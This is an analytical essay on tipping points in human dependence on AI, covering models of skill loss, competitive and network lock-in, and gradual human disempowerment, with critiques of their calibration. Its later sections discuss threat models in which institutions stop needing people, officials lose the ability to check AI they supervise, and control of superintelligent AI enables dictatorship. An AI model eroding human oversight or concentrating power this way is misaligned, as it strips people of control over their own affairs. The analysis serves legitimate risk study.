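### A threshold at 85% of human ability?

The benefit B has no unit, so nobody can look up whether a real AI system has passed 0.96. *The enrichment paradox*, by the engineers Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, offers a threshold that is easier to compare with real systems. It lies at an AI capability of about 0.85, where 1 is the level of a human expert. With s for a person's skill, p for her reliance, A for the AI's capability and P for the population's average reliance, the equations are:

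ds/dt = α(s + 0.01)(1 − s)(1 − p) − βsp

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × [γ(A − s) + δP]

Practice, forgetting and the comparison with the AI work much as they do in Huang and Vishnoi's model. The 0.01 lets people who have lost all their skill start learning again, though slowly. The main addition is social pressure, which makes a person rely on AI more when others do. The parameters α, β and γ set how fast people learn, forget and respond to the AI's lead, and δ sets the strength of social pressure.

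Park, Kim and Han simulated 100 people for 200 steps at each of 50 levels of AI capability, and repeated every simulation 50 times. Average skill ended above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but it ended at 0.59 when capability was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90, and 0.05 at 0.95.

This fall is steepest at 0.85, but the stable states of the underlying equations change only at 1. Below 1, a population with full skill and no delegation is stable, and so is one with no skill and full delegation. At 1, the skilled state stops being stable.

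Park, Kim and Han attribute the earlier collapse to random variation, which pushes some people across the boundary between the two states. The outcome also depends on the starting point. Everyone in the simulation begins with a skill of about 0.8 and a reliance of about 10%. With the baseline rates, no randomness and an AI capability of 0.9, the equations predict that such a population becomes dependent, while one that starts with a skill of 0.95 and a reliance of 2% keeps its skill. The threshold of 0.85 therefore describes one imagined population. It stays between about 0.82 and 0.92 when the rates of learning and forgetting, the social pressure and the range of tasks vary, but those tests did not vary the starting point.

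Social influence also has little effect in this model. Varying the social pressure from zero to four times its baseline moves the threshold only between 0.845 and 0.895. The simulated people tip at about the same time mainly because they start out alike and face the same AI. Some of the other simulations show a more collective effect. In these, 2% of people leave at each step and their replacements arrive with the population's average skill, so a generation that has lost a skill passes less of it on. This speeds up the decline, though the result is similar when newcomers always arrive with a skill of 0.5.

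### What the calibration can show

Park, Kim and Han based the speed of forgetting in their model on studies of exam performance, endoscopy, navigation and flying. For each skill, they took one measured decline and calculated the rate that would produce it. For example, a 17% fall over four sessions gives a rate of 0.047 per session. Some rate will always fit a single data point, as they acknowledge, so the calculation cannot test the model.

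Park, Kim and Han also compare their model with mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores. Fitting a separate straight line to each country works even better but takes 30 parameters in total, which is some reason to prefer the model.

This comparison measures reliance by the share of people who use the internet. Most of the period came before chatbots, and internet use is a poor guide to how much schoolwork pupils delegate. More importantly, the fit uses only the equation for skill and takes reliance from the internet figures, which leaves out the feedback from falling skill to greater reliance. The model has no tipping point without that feedback, so even a perfect fit to the scores would not be evidence of a threshold.

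Another difficulty is that AI has already passed 0.85. Park, Kim and Han divide AI scores by those of human experts on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law. The average ratio is 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. In the simulation, a capability of 0.95 leaves people with about a twentieth of full skill.

No such collapse has happened so far, but this does not refute the model, because its time steps have no fixed length. 200 steps last about six years if the simulated skill fades as fast as the endoscopists' skill, and 250 years if it fades as fast as the pilots'. Exam scores also overstate how well an AI does a whole job, as Park, Kim and Han note. But a threshold that AI has already passed, with consequences due anywhere from a few years to a few centuries from now, is of little use for deciding when to stop. Park, Kim and Han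 call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model rather than an established fact.

The claim that the loss is irreversible is weaker still. *The enrichment paradox* warns that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Its supplement says that going from no skill to half of full skill, with all AI removed, takes about 2,000 steps, but solving the published equation with the published rates gives about 92. Skill takes about 92 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 under full delegation, so recovery is no slower than the loss. People in this model stay dependent mainly because they keep choosing the AI, which is better at the work than they are. If they stopped using it, they could relearn the work.

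Another, more hopeful objection is that people might use the time they save to get better at something else. Park, Kim and Han test it by adding a second skill. If people spend all the time they save on the second skill, their combined skill ends slightly above its starting level. This works only while the AI is bad at the second skill, and both skills collapse once the AI is good at both.

### Contagion and collective choice

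Reliance might also spread like a disease. In *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026), Ricard Solé and eight co-authors, including Krakauer, divide people into uncoupled, coupled and persistently dependent users of language models. Envisioning's glossary entry *Cognitive Virus* (2026) describes coupled use as regular but reversible, and persistent dependence as use that has displaced the underlying skill. People move between these states through social transmission, recovery and collective reinforcement. Past a critical threshold, a small increase in adoption can cause a rapid shift towards dependence and an abrupt loss of competence.

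Contagion alone does not produce a tipping point in the strict sense. In the textbook model of a disease people can catch again, an infection dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case. If each causes 1.05, about 5% of people end up infected at any time, and if each causes 1.5, a third do. Infections rise gradually from zero as this number passes one, and fall back along the same path when it drops. Hysteresis, where the path back is different, requires an added mechanism, such as the collective reinforcement that Solé and his co-authors include. People may pick up a habit more easily, or find it harder to drop, when everyone around them has it. How strong this effect is for language models is an empirical question, and their model is not supported by population data.

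Krakauer gets a similar result from a game in which people either learn a skill or outsource it to a tool. The share who learn it, y, changes according to

dy/dt = y(1 − y) × (cost of outsourcing − cost of learning)

Outsourcing a skill carries the risk that the tool will fail. Suppose the burden of learning the skill is 10 and the harm from a failure is 1,000, on the same scale. Outsourcing is then better as long as the chance of failure is below 1%. Krakauer finds that if people give enough weight to catastrophic failures, they outsource only when the chance of failure is close to zero.

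The game has two stable states, one in which almost everyone learns and one in which almost everyone outsources. This requires outsourcing to become more attractive, compared with learning, as more people do it. For example, a tool might become more dependable as more people use it. If it became less dependable because too few people could spot its mistakes, some people would go back to learning, and the population could settle into a mix of learners and outsourcers.

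Krakauer treats individual hysteresis and collective lock-in as one phenomenon at two scales. Frigerio and colleagues' model complicates this view, because in it greater individual persistence reduces collective lock-in. People who stick with their choices preserve a pool of skilled workers for others to copy.

### What the models leave out

All four models can produce two stable states, but each depends on a feedback whose strength nobody has measured in a real population. *The enrichment paradox* also leaves out crowding. In Krakauer's game, people either learn the skill or don't, with nothing in between. Frigerio and colleagues assume that anyone can meet anyone, whereas real people mostly copy their coworkers.

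Frigerio and colleagues and Park, Kim and Han both keep the quality of AI fixed. In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) let it change together with human cognition and the quality of the data that people and AI produce. If AI gets worse because it trains on poor AI-generated text, people have a reason to go back to working by hand, unless they have forgotten how. But if AI improves for other reasons, it can push a population past a threshold, just as it can push a single user past one.

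The most important assumption may be that AI is equally useful to skilled and unskilled people. The feedback weakens if AI is worth more to skilled people, as in Caosun and Aral's model. In the simple version of Frigerio and colleagues' model with crowding at 0.25, the tipping point disappears if skill is worth at least three quarters as much to someone using AI as to someone working by hand. Whether skill is worth that much probably depends on how often the AI makes mistakes that only a skilled person would catch.

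None of these models includes a government, a union or any other way for people to act together, so they may make the lock-in look more complete than it is. In the simple version, with B at 0.6, a skill half-life of 60 days and everyone using AI, nobody would gain by giving it up alone. But if everyone agreed to work by hand, their skill would pass 0.6 after about 80 days, and from then on they would be better off working by hand than going back to AI. They would be worse off until then, and relearning might take longer than the model assumes.

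## How do network effects and competition make opting out costly?

An accounting firm could be unable to give up AI even if all its staff could still prepare tax returns by hand. Suppose its rivals use AI to prepare returns and charge half as much, and its clients have come to expect an answer within the hour. Few clients would pay for returns done by hand. In the models of skill loss, people keep delegating because they have forgotten how to do the work. Retraining would not help this firm, because other people's choices have made its manual work too expensive to sell.

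### Waiting for others to go first

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the standard model of choices that depend on how many others have already made them. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does. This is different from the threshold at which a whole system tips. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with thresholds running from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody else joins in.

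The same arithmetic applies to 100 accounting firms deciding whether to use AI. A firm's threshold may be low because its owner likes new software, or high because its clients are wary, and each rival that adopts AI makes it harder to hold out. All 100 firms could adopt it in one city and only one in another, even though 99 of the firms are the same in both. The difference would not show that accountants in the first city are enthusiasts and those in the second are sceptics, an inference Granovetter warns against. Likewise, near-universal use of AI would not show that most firms had wanted it.

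If F(x) is the share of firms with a personal threshold of at most x, and r(t) is the share that has adopted AI by round t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and adoption stops where F(r) = r. The average threshold reveals little about where that is. Granovetter works out the case of a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is just below 12.2, about 6 people in 100 end up joining. Just above 12.2, nearly all of them do.

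Whether a cascade spreads also depends on chance. If groups of 100 are drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, the cascade stops at zero or one person in about half of them, because no one in the group has a threshold of 0 or no one has a threshold of 1. Real cascades may be less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps. In the second city, one firm trying AI on a whim would restart the cascade.

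Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, measured personal thresholds in 399 people, who decided whether to take a real-money gamble when none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had taken it. When the odds were good and fully visible, only 14% let their peers' choices affect their own, compared with 58% when half the information was hidden. This suggests that firms copy each other most while AI's benefits are unclear, and that this copying should fade as the benefits become known. The experiment did not include competitive pressure, which arises because one firm's choice changes what another can earn. That pressure would remain even if everyone knew exactly how good AI was.

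It is also hard to say how many firms have adopted AI. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, 9.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, up from 3.7% in autumn 2023. A 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which covers more large organisations, found that 88% were using AI in at least one part of the business. Depending on which survey she uses, a manager waiting for half of her competitors to adopt AI could think this is still far off or happened long ago.

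A complete cascade becomes lock-in only if something makes leaving harder than joining was. Suppose all 100 firms in the first city use AI and can drop it as easily as they took it up. If the firm with a threshold of 0 gives it up, the firm with a threshold of 99 sees only 98 others using AI, so it stops too. The firm with a threshold of 98 then sees only 97, and so on until nobody uses AI. Each move causes exactly one more, a loop gain of 1, whether firms are adopting AI or dropping it.

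### How an early lead becomes permanent

One candidate is increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, shows how this can lock an economy into one technology through small accidents early on. The model already appears in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive in random order and choose once. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. For someone who prefers A, the payoffs are

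Choosing A: a + r × n(A)

Choosing B: b + r × n(B)

Here n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, a is larger than b, and r is the benefit that each earlier user brings. She abandons the technology she prefers when

n(B) − n(A) > (a − b) ÷ r

Suppose clients choose between bookkeeping by people and bookkeeping by AI, and each earlier user of a service adds 0.1 points to its value. A client who values the human service by 6 points more will switch once AI is more than 60 users ahead. Clients who prefer AI have a similar limit. While the lead stays between the two limits, it rises and falls at random. Once it crosses either limit, every new client chooses the leading service, so the lead can only grow. If the clients who prefer AI give it up when the human service is 20 users ahead, the human service wins about three times in four. Someone who knew every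 client's preferences could calculate those odds but could not predict which service would win.

The technology that wins is not always the better one. In one of Arthur's examples, the first user gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, so everyone chooses A, even though B would have been better for a large number of users. By the time there are that many users, a small subsidy for B does not change which technology people choose.

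Arthur's result requires returns that keep increasing. If they level off, the two technologies can share the market. Some benefits of AI adoption probably level off. An accounting firm gains when it can hire people who already know its software and when clients send their records in the right format, but the software's ten-thousandth user adds less to these benefits than its hundredth. Users in Arthur's model also choose only once, whereas a firm can reconsider when its contract ends.

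### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to an inventor's efforts to stop the typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had little more than 5,000 of them, and rival designs that did not jam were appearing. Then the first touch typists learned on Remington's keyboard. Typists wanted to learn the layout most offices had, and offices wanted the layout most typists knew. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. By about 1905 Remington's main rivals were offering QWERTY too.

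David argues that the industry standardised on the wrong layout. The evidence is a wartime US Navy experiment that recovered the cost of retraining typists on August Dvorak's alternative keyboard within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They describe their search for the Navy study in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason magazine. The study compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard with 18 retrained on QWERTY, but it measured the two groups' starting speeds differently, which cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

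The criticism is convincing about the layout's quality. It does little to undermine David's explanation of why the layout lasted, but a lasting standard does no harm if the alternative is no better.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate harmless persistence from two kinds of mistake. In the first, people choose an option that turns out badly, but nobody could have known it would. In the second, people stay where they are despite a known and feasible way to reach a better option. Only the second kind could have been remedied, and they think it is rare because anyone who fixes it can profit. The owner of a better technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. Early leads can also disappear. Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American market almost to itself for about two years, but VHS overtook it within months because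 VHS tapes ran longer.

This argument is weaker for delegation than for video recorders. Nobody owns the practice of doing tax returns by hand, so nobody could subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. A professional body or a government might provide the subsidy, but not for profit.

By this standard, a society would be in harmful, remediable lock-in to AI if most delegators would be better off delegating less, even after counting what they would lose by switching, and if they knew this and had a workable way to cut back, such as a rule or an agreement, but did not use it. Complaining about AI while using it would not be enough, nor would regretting a choice that looked sensible at the time.

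### Rivals who delegate

The evidence that comes closest to meeting this test is in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), which measured what parents would pay for AI tools for their teenagers' education. About 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom each named a price for a three-month premium subscription in several scenarios, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80% of teenagers in their region used AI. Demand rose steeply with other teenagers' use, and social forces raised willingness to pay by more than 60%.

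Some parents also read about a study in which students who had used AI later did worse without it. Bursztyn and colleagues found that these parents came to think less well of AI and became more likely to favour banning it in schools, but their demand for the subscription did not change. Hearing about other teenagers' use did little to change how good parents thought AI was, which suggests that they were worried about their child falling behind.

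Many parents would therefore buy a product they would also like to see restricted for everyone. This is the structure of harmful lock-in, although the experiment did not test whether a ban would work or do more good than harm. The experiment also does not establish a tipping point, because the prices parents offered do not show whether the loop gain is above 1.

Firms plausibly face the same pressure, but there is less direct evidence for it. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates companies, using AI to generate their reasoning. In one run, a cautious financial firm buys an AI system because most of the market already has one. This illustrates the pressure but does not show how often real managers act on it.

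In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a related race between two companies developing a dangerous technology. When the danger is small compared with the profit from going further, each company continues whatever its rival does. When the danger is large, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. They can then coordinate if each quickly sees that the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes.

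Unlike AI developers, an accounting firm that delegates too much mainly endangers itself and its clients, but visibility matters in both cases. A firm can easily claim that people prepare its clients' tax returns, and its rivals have little chance of checking, so an agreement to limit delegation would probably need inspections.

### Services without a human route

People can also delegate to AI because the alternative has closed. Suppose a tax office spends £1 million a year on a telephone line staffed by people. With 100,000 calls a year, each call costs £10. If 90% of callers move to a chatbot and the office keeps the same staff, each remaining call costs £100. The office could limit this increase by cutting staff as calls fall, but the line would still need some minimum of people, training and equipment. The line now looks hard to justify, and if the office closes it, the last 10,000 callers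 have to use the chatbot even if they dislike it.

Each person who switches from the human route to AI makes the human route less likely to survive for everyone else, which is a network effect. This resembles David's "technical interrelatedness", in which the value of a typist's skill depended on which machines offices bought. Similarly, an accountant who works on paper needs a tax office that accepts paper.

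The evidence that network effects and competition discourage opting out is mostly anecdotal, and some of it suggests the opposite. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. A tax office has less reason than Klarna to reopen a phone line staffed by people, because it has no competitors and the people it serves can't leave.

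### Employers who stop training beginners

Junior accountants used to learn by preparing simple returns. If AI does these more cheaply, a firm that still hires juniors is paying mainly for their future skill, which they may take to a rival. David makes the same point about typewriters, noting that employers had little reason to pay for training that a typist could easily take elsewhere. Each firm would rather hire experienced people trained by another firm. If they all do this, the supply of experienced accountants runs out when today's accountants retire, even though none of them has lost any skill.

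Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. This estimate allows for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

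This is consistent with firms replacing beginners, but it could have other causes. Interest rates rose at around the same time, and technology companies were cutting back after heavy hiring during the pandemic. Lower employment among the young also does not prove that there will be too few trained people. Firms may have been training more than they needed, or may find other ways to teach. Any lock-in would come later, as it did for the imaginary tax office that stopped training examiners.

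### People who stop adding to shared knowledge

A programmer who solves a problem and posts the answer online helps strangers for years, but if she asks an AI instead, only she benefits.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model this loss in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). In their model, a good decision combines general knowledge, which everyone shares, with knowledge of one's own situation. People who work out a problem themselves learn about their own situation and also add a little to general knowledge. They ignore this second benefit when deciding how hard to work, because it goes to others. AI advice about a person's own situation replaces some of her effort. Her decisions improve at first, but she adds less to general knowledge. If people cut their effort readily enough and the AI is accurate enough, the economy can tip into a state where general knowledge eventually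 vanishes. People may therefore be better off with moderately accurate AI than very accurate AI. Better ways of pooling what people learn make the collapse less likely.

In the model, people are the source of general knowledge. The conclusion would be weaker if AI made discoveries of its own or passed on what it learned from one user to others.

There is some evidence that AI use can weaken the alternatives to it. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about a quarter relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. The fall was not limited to duplicate or low-quality posts. A less active forum is less useful even to people who never use AI, because fewer members are there to answer. The study measured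 posting activity, so it doesn't show whether programmers as a whole now know less.

### What works against tipping

Crowding, which holds back AI use in some models of skill loss, also limits competitive pressure between firms. In Arthur's model, technologies that become less attractive as they spread always share the market. Hydroelectric power is one such technology, because the best dam sites are used first.

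Some customers will also pay more for human work, or think less of people who use AI instead. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2025) report a vignette experiment in which choosing AI over a human expert led to more regret on average. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that people used AI recommendations less when they worried about how this would look to others. These attitudes slow adoption while it is low. But Kornowicz and Thommes also found that the extra regret was smaller when AI was presented as the norm, so these attitudes may weaken as AI use becomes common, when a check on adoption is needed.

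Competition among AI suppliers protects customers from being locked in to one supplier, but not from becoming dependent on AI. *Competition, Switching, and Control in Coupled Adoption-Opinion Dynamics* (Alutto, Dabbene and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which several technologies can coexist indefinitely because dissatisfied users switch between them. Non-users eventually disappear, but only because the model assumes that people who adopt a technology never go back to using none. The outcome is still realistic. An accounting firm, for example, may be able to choose among five AI systems but unable to operate without using at least one.

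Tasks that AI does badly are probably the strongest protection against lock-in. Arthur mentions two cotton-spinning machines that shared the market until the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton. Accountants may likewise keep the awkward cases while AI takes the routine ones. Those cases would sustain some human firms, training and public discussion. How long this lasts depends on AI's progress and on whether people can learn to handle awkward cases without first doing routine ones.

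### Can a minority reverse it?

If most people would prefer to delegate less, a committed minority might be able to start the change. Centola and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 with an online game. The game repeatedly paired players within small groups, showed each pair a picture of a face, and paid them if both gave it the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters added confederates who always used a different one. Most of the group switched to the new name when confederates made up about 25% of it, but smaller minorities failed. In one case, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

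The figure varies. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) report in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* that most estimates fall between 20 and 30%. In many of their simulations, a committed minority that moved around the network always won eventually, and its size mainly affected how long that took. The simulated people simply copy whatever most of their neighbours have recently done.

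Delegation is harder to reverse than the choice of name in the naming game, where players did not care which name won and lost nothing by switching. An accounting firm that gives up AI has higher costs from the first day, and may lose its clients before enough rivals follow. A minority of refusers would have to survive long enough to be copied. The experiment is a better guide to habits that people keep up mainly because others do, such as using AI to write emails to colleagues. A committed minority of enthusiasts could also bring AI into an office that had managed well without it.

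Australia's ban on social media for young teenagers shows how hard it can be to leave a network that others still use. A May 2026 brief from the Becker Friedman Institute reported that roughly one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 had complied, about the share that was enough in Centola's game. But these teenagers would have thought it worthwhile to comply only if about two thirds of their age group had done so, and the researchers expected compliance to fall. Accounting firms that wanted to delegate less could avoid having to go first by signing a pledge that took effect only once enough rivals had signed.

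## Is there a point at which people lose political and economic influence for good?

Collective disempowerment is a society's loss of control over its own affairs. A society could depend on AI as heavily as it depends on electricity without losing that control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts such a loss as permanent if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Spaniards under Franco arguably lacked meaningful influence for decades but still had realistic means of restoring it.

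### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, gives the fullest argument that AI could cause people to lose influence permanently. It starts from the claim that governments, markets and cultures give people what they want, though far from perfectly, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Companies need workers, who are also their customers. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Ideologies need living followers, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out.

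Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people's influence may depend more on being needed than on voting, though people rarely notice this because they have always been needed. A dictator who cancels elections still has to feed the workforce and keep the army loyal. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. But AI could eventually do nearly all tasks better or more cheaply, and competition would push firms and governments to use it.

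Institutions that no longer need people would have less reason to serve them. A state that relies on income tax has a reason to fund schools, because educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies supplied the revenue instead, voters could still demand schools, but the state would lose no revenue by refusing. AI would also make institutions better at whatever they already profit from, including things that are bad for people, such as encouraging compulsive viewing.

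Losses in one area could then cause losses in others. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and shift rules and public attitudes in favour of more automation. Attempts to make up for lost wages can also weaken people's position. If a government taxed AI companies to pay every citizen an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living at a time when it no longer depended on them for revenue.

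At the end of this process, people can no longer control resources or influence outcomes. In the milder version, they may be richer than ever but decide very little. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

### Gradual causes, permanent result

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "gradual" because they argue that small improvements in AI are enough to cause it, without a sudden jump in ability or a plot by AI systems to seize power. They do not claim that influence falls at a steady rate. In one of their illustrations, AI takes over tasks until none are left, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete.

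They are less definite about permanence. In the abstract, they warn that the process "could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence", while in the executive summary they state that the disempowerment "would be global and permanent". They add in the conclusion that it is still possible to intervene. They do not identify a point of no return, and they list the location of any tipping points as a question for future research. Their argument would hold even if there were none, since a steady decline can also be hard to reverse. According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, Krook (2025) does predict a tipping point, reached through a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy.

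### The case for smooth decline

People exert influence through thousands of separate institutions, including parliaments, courts, unions, newspapers and town councils. Each adopts AI for its own reasons and at its own speed. A tax office might automate its audits within five years, while human juries continue for another fifty. Countries differ too. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička expects AI to spread at several speeds because the European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States does, and China's ruling party tightly controls its use.

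Within each institution, influence is a matter of degree. A minister who used to reject one in five of her officials' recommendations might reject one in ten of an AI's, and later one in fifty. No single rejection is the last one that mattered, so, as with the change from Latin to French, there would be no exact date on which people lost control.

### The case for thresholds

Some kinds of influence work only while the government depends on people enough. A general strike threatens a government only if the government needs the money or work that the strike withholds. Suppose a state collects £100 billion a year and could keep its army, police and computers running on £30 billion. While AI companies pay £20 billion in tax, a strike that cut off all other revenue could bring the government down. Once they pay £30 billion, the government could outlast the strike, provided that the AI companies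 could operate without the strikers. The strike would therefore lose this power when AI companies supply 30% of revenue, long before taxes on wages stop mattering to the budget.

Oil states are the closest real example, because governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues that governments must pass it before they lose the incentive to look after people who no longer fund them. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens are fairly well off on average, but they cannot vote out their king. Norway also has oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. If the same kind of income can sustain either democracy or autocracy, depending on which came first, that would be bistability. But Norway kept taxing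 its people heavily, so its government still depended on them for revenue.

Armed forces may have a sharper threshold. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A government with a few automated units still needs most of its soldiers to obey. Once those units could defeat everyone else, a soldier's refusal would no longer matter. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that whoever controls a superintelligent AI could defeat any opposition, so even an AI that does what its owners want would by default lead to a global dictatorship. This requires one group to be far ahead, because if several rivals had systems of similar strength, none could count on winning.

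The economy may also have a threshold, past which automation no longer needs workers' savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a transition in which those savings at first help pay for the machines that replace workers. Suppose that continued automation takes 22% of national income each year, that machine owners save half of their income, and that workers save a tenth of theirs. When owners receive 30% of national income, they save 15% of it and workers save the other 7% that automation needs. When owners receive 44%, they can pay for automation alone. Falling wages can slow automation only before that point. Crossing the threshold removes only one source of influence, though, because parliament could still tax or ban the machines.

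Officials can also lose the ability to check the systems they supervise. A tax examiner can supervise an AI by comparing its case files with bank records. If the files become so long that she needs a second AI to summarise them, her approval is only as reliable as the summary, which she has no independent way to check.

### A proposed "reversibility threshold"

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, builds a model around this last kind of loss. Governments chase visible crises, so experts on slower problems leave, and AI takes over more decisions. With fewer experts, the government is less able to question the AI, and delegates more. The "reversibility threshold" is the point beyond which normal institutional processes cannot rebuild what the government has lost. With Sahoo's baseline rates, the main equation is

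C(t + 1) = C(t) × [1 − 0.08 × D(t) − 0.09 × U(t)]

Here C is people's capacity to contest and change the AI's recommendations, and D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, which rises as C falls. U is 1 in years when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. An institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, or more than half in four years. Sahoo puts the threshold at 15 to 20 years with these rates, and at 8 to 50 years with other rates. Standard safeguards, such as formal ways to contest decisions, delay the threshold but do not prevent it.

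Sahoo concludes that the threshold does not depend on the particular rates. But nothing in the equation lets capacity grow, so losses are permanent even if an institution stops delegating altogether. If an institution instead regained 5% of its missing capacity every year, its capacity would settle at about 23% under full delegation, and ending the delegation would gradually restore the rest.

The paper's historical evidence does not support the threshold either. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and says this was a drop from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. But total federal spending in 2007 was about $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion was less than 6% of it.

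The verbal argument is better than the equation. Rebuilding a team of experts takes money every year, and a government could instead spend less on an AI that does similar work. It could still rebuild the team, but at every budget it would have a reason not to. A government could escape this lock-in by protecting the experts' budget in law, which is close to what Sahoo recommends.

### When the ability to respond is what fails

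In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens people's ability to respond to it, which lets the threat grow. For example, a criminal gang taking over a city intimidates witnesses, bribes police officers and gains a reputation that keeps everyone else quiet, and each success makes the next one easier. The gang may stop the city from understanding the problem, agreeing on a response or carrying it out, and any one of these failures can be enough for the gang to win. The point of no return usually comes well before the gang controls everything.

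Delegation to AI could work in the same way if it weakened the institutions that would otherwise limit it. For example, a legislature that relies on AI for all its analysis would find it hard to judge whether it relies on AI too much.

People may also lose a power without noticing until they try to use it, just as a bank can be insolvent for months before its depositors ask for their money and find out. Suppose a parliament has approved an AI-drafted budget every year for a decade. Nobody will know whether its members can still write a budget themselves until they reject a draft and try. If they fail, the loss will look sudden even if the ability declined steadily over the ten years, so a sudden discovery is poor evidence of a tipping point.

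### Ten institutions, ten thresholds

A smooth national decline in people's influence can consist of many local tipping points. For example, a country might have ten institutions, such as its parliament, courts, army, tax office and press, that each give people 10 points of influence. The first tips when the country's overall reliance on AI reaches 5%, the second at 15%, and so on up to 95% for the tenth. When an institution tips, people lose its 10 points evenly over two years.

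If reliance starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points a year, one institution tips every two years, beginning in year one. Each starts to lose influence as soon as the previous one has lost all of its own. Total influence therefore falls by a steady 5 points a year from year one to year 21, and someone who saw only the total would find no threshold.

The effect of the thresholds becomes clear when the country tries to reduce its reliance on AI. Suppose an institution recovers only if reliance drops 40 percentage points below the level at which it tipped. When reliance reaches 50%, five institutions have tipped, and influence settles at 50. If the country then cuts reliance to 30%, none of them recovers. Giving up AI entirely would restore only the fifth, which tipped at 45% and recovers at 5%. Lower reliance alone cannot restore the other four. If there were no thresholds and influence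 were 100 minus reliance, the decline would have looked much the same, but cutting reliance to 30% would have raised influence to 70.

The analysis so far assumes that each institution tips independently. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses spread from one institution to another. If so, each institution that tips lowers the thresholds for the rest. If people instead respond to a loss by defending other institutions more fiercely, the loss raises those thresholds.

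| Effect of each loss on the remaining thresholds | Institutions that tip | Reliance when the last one tips | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises them by 5 points | 7 | 95% | 19 |
| None | 10 | 95% | 19 |
| Lowers them by 4 points | 10 | 59% | 12 |
| Lowers them by 8 points | 10 | 23% | 5 |
| Lowers them by 10 points or more | 10 | 5% | 1 |

The thresholds are 10 points apart, so when each loss lowers the others by 10, the loop gain is 1. The first loss sets off the second, which sets off the third, and the whole country tips at once. If the thresholds were closer together, a weaker link between the losses would be enough.

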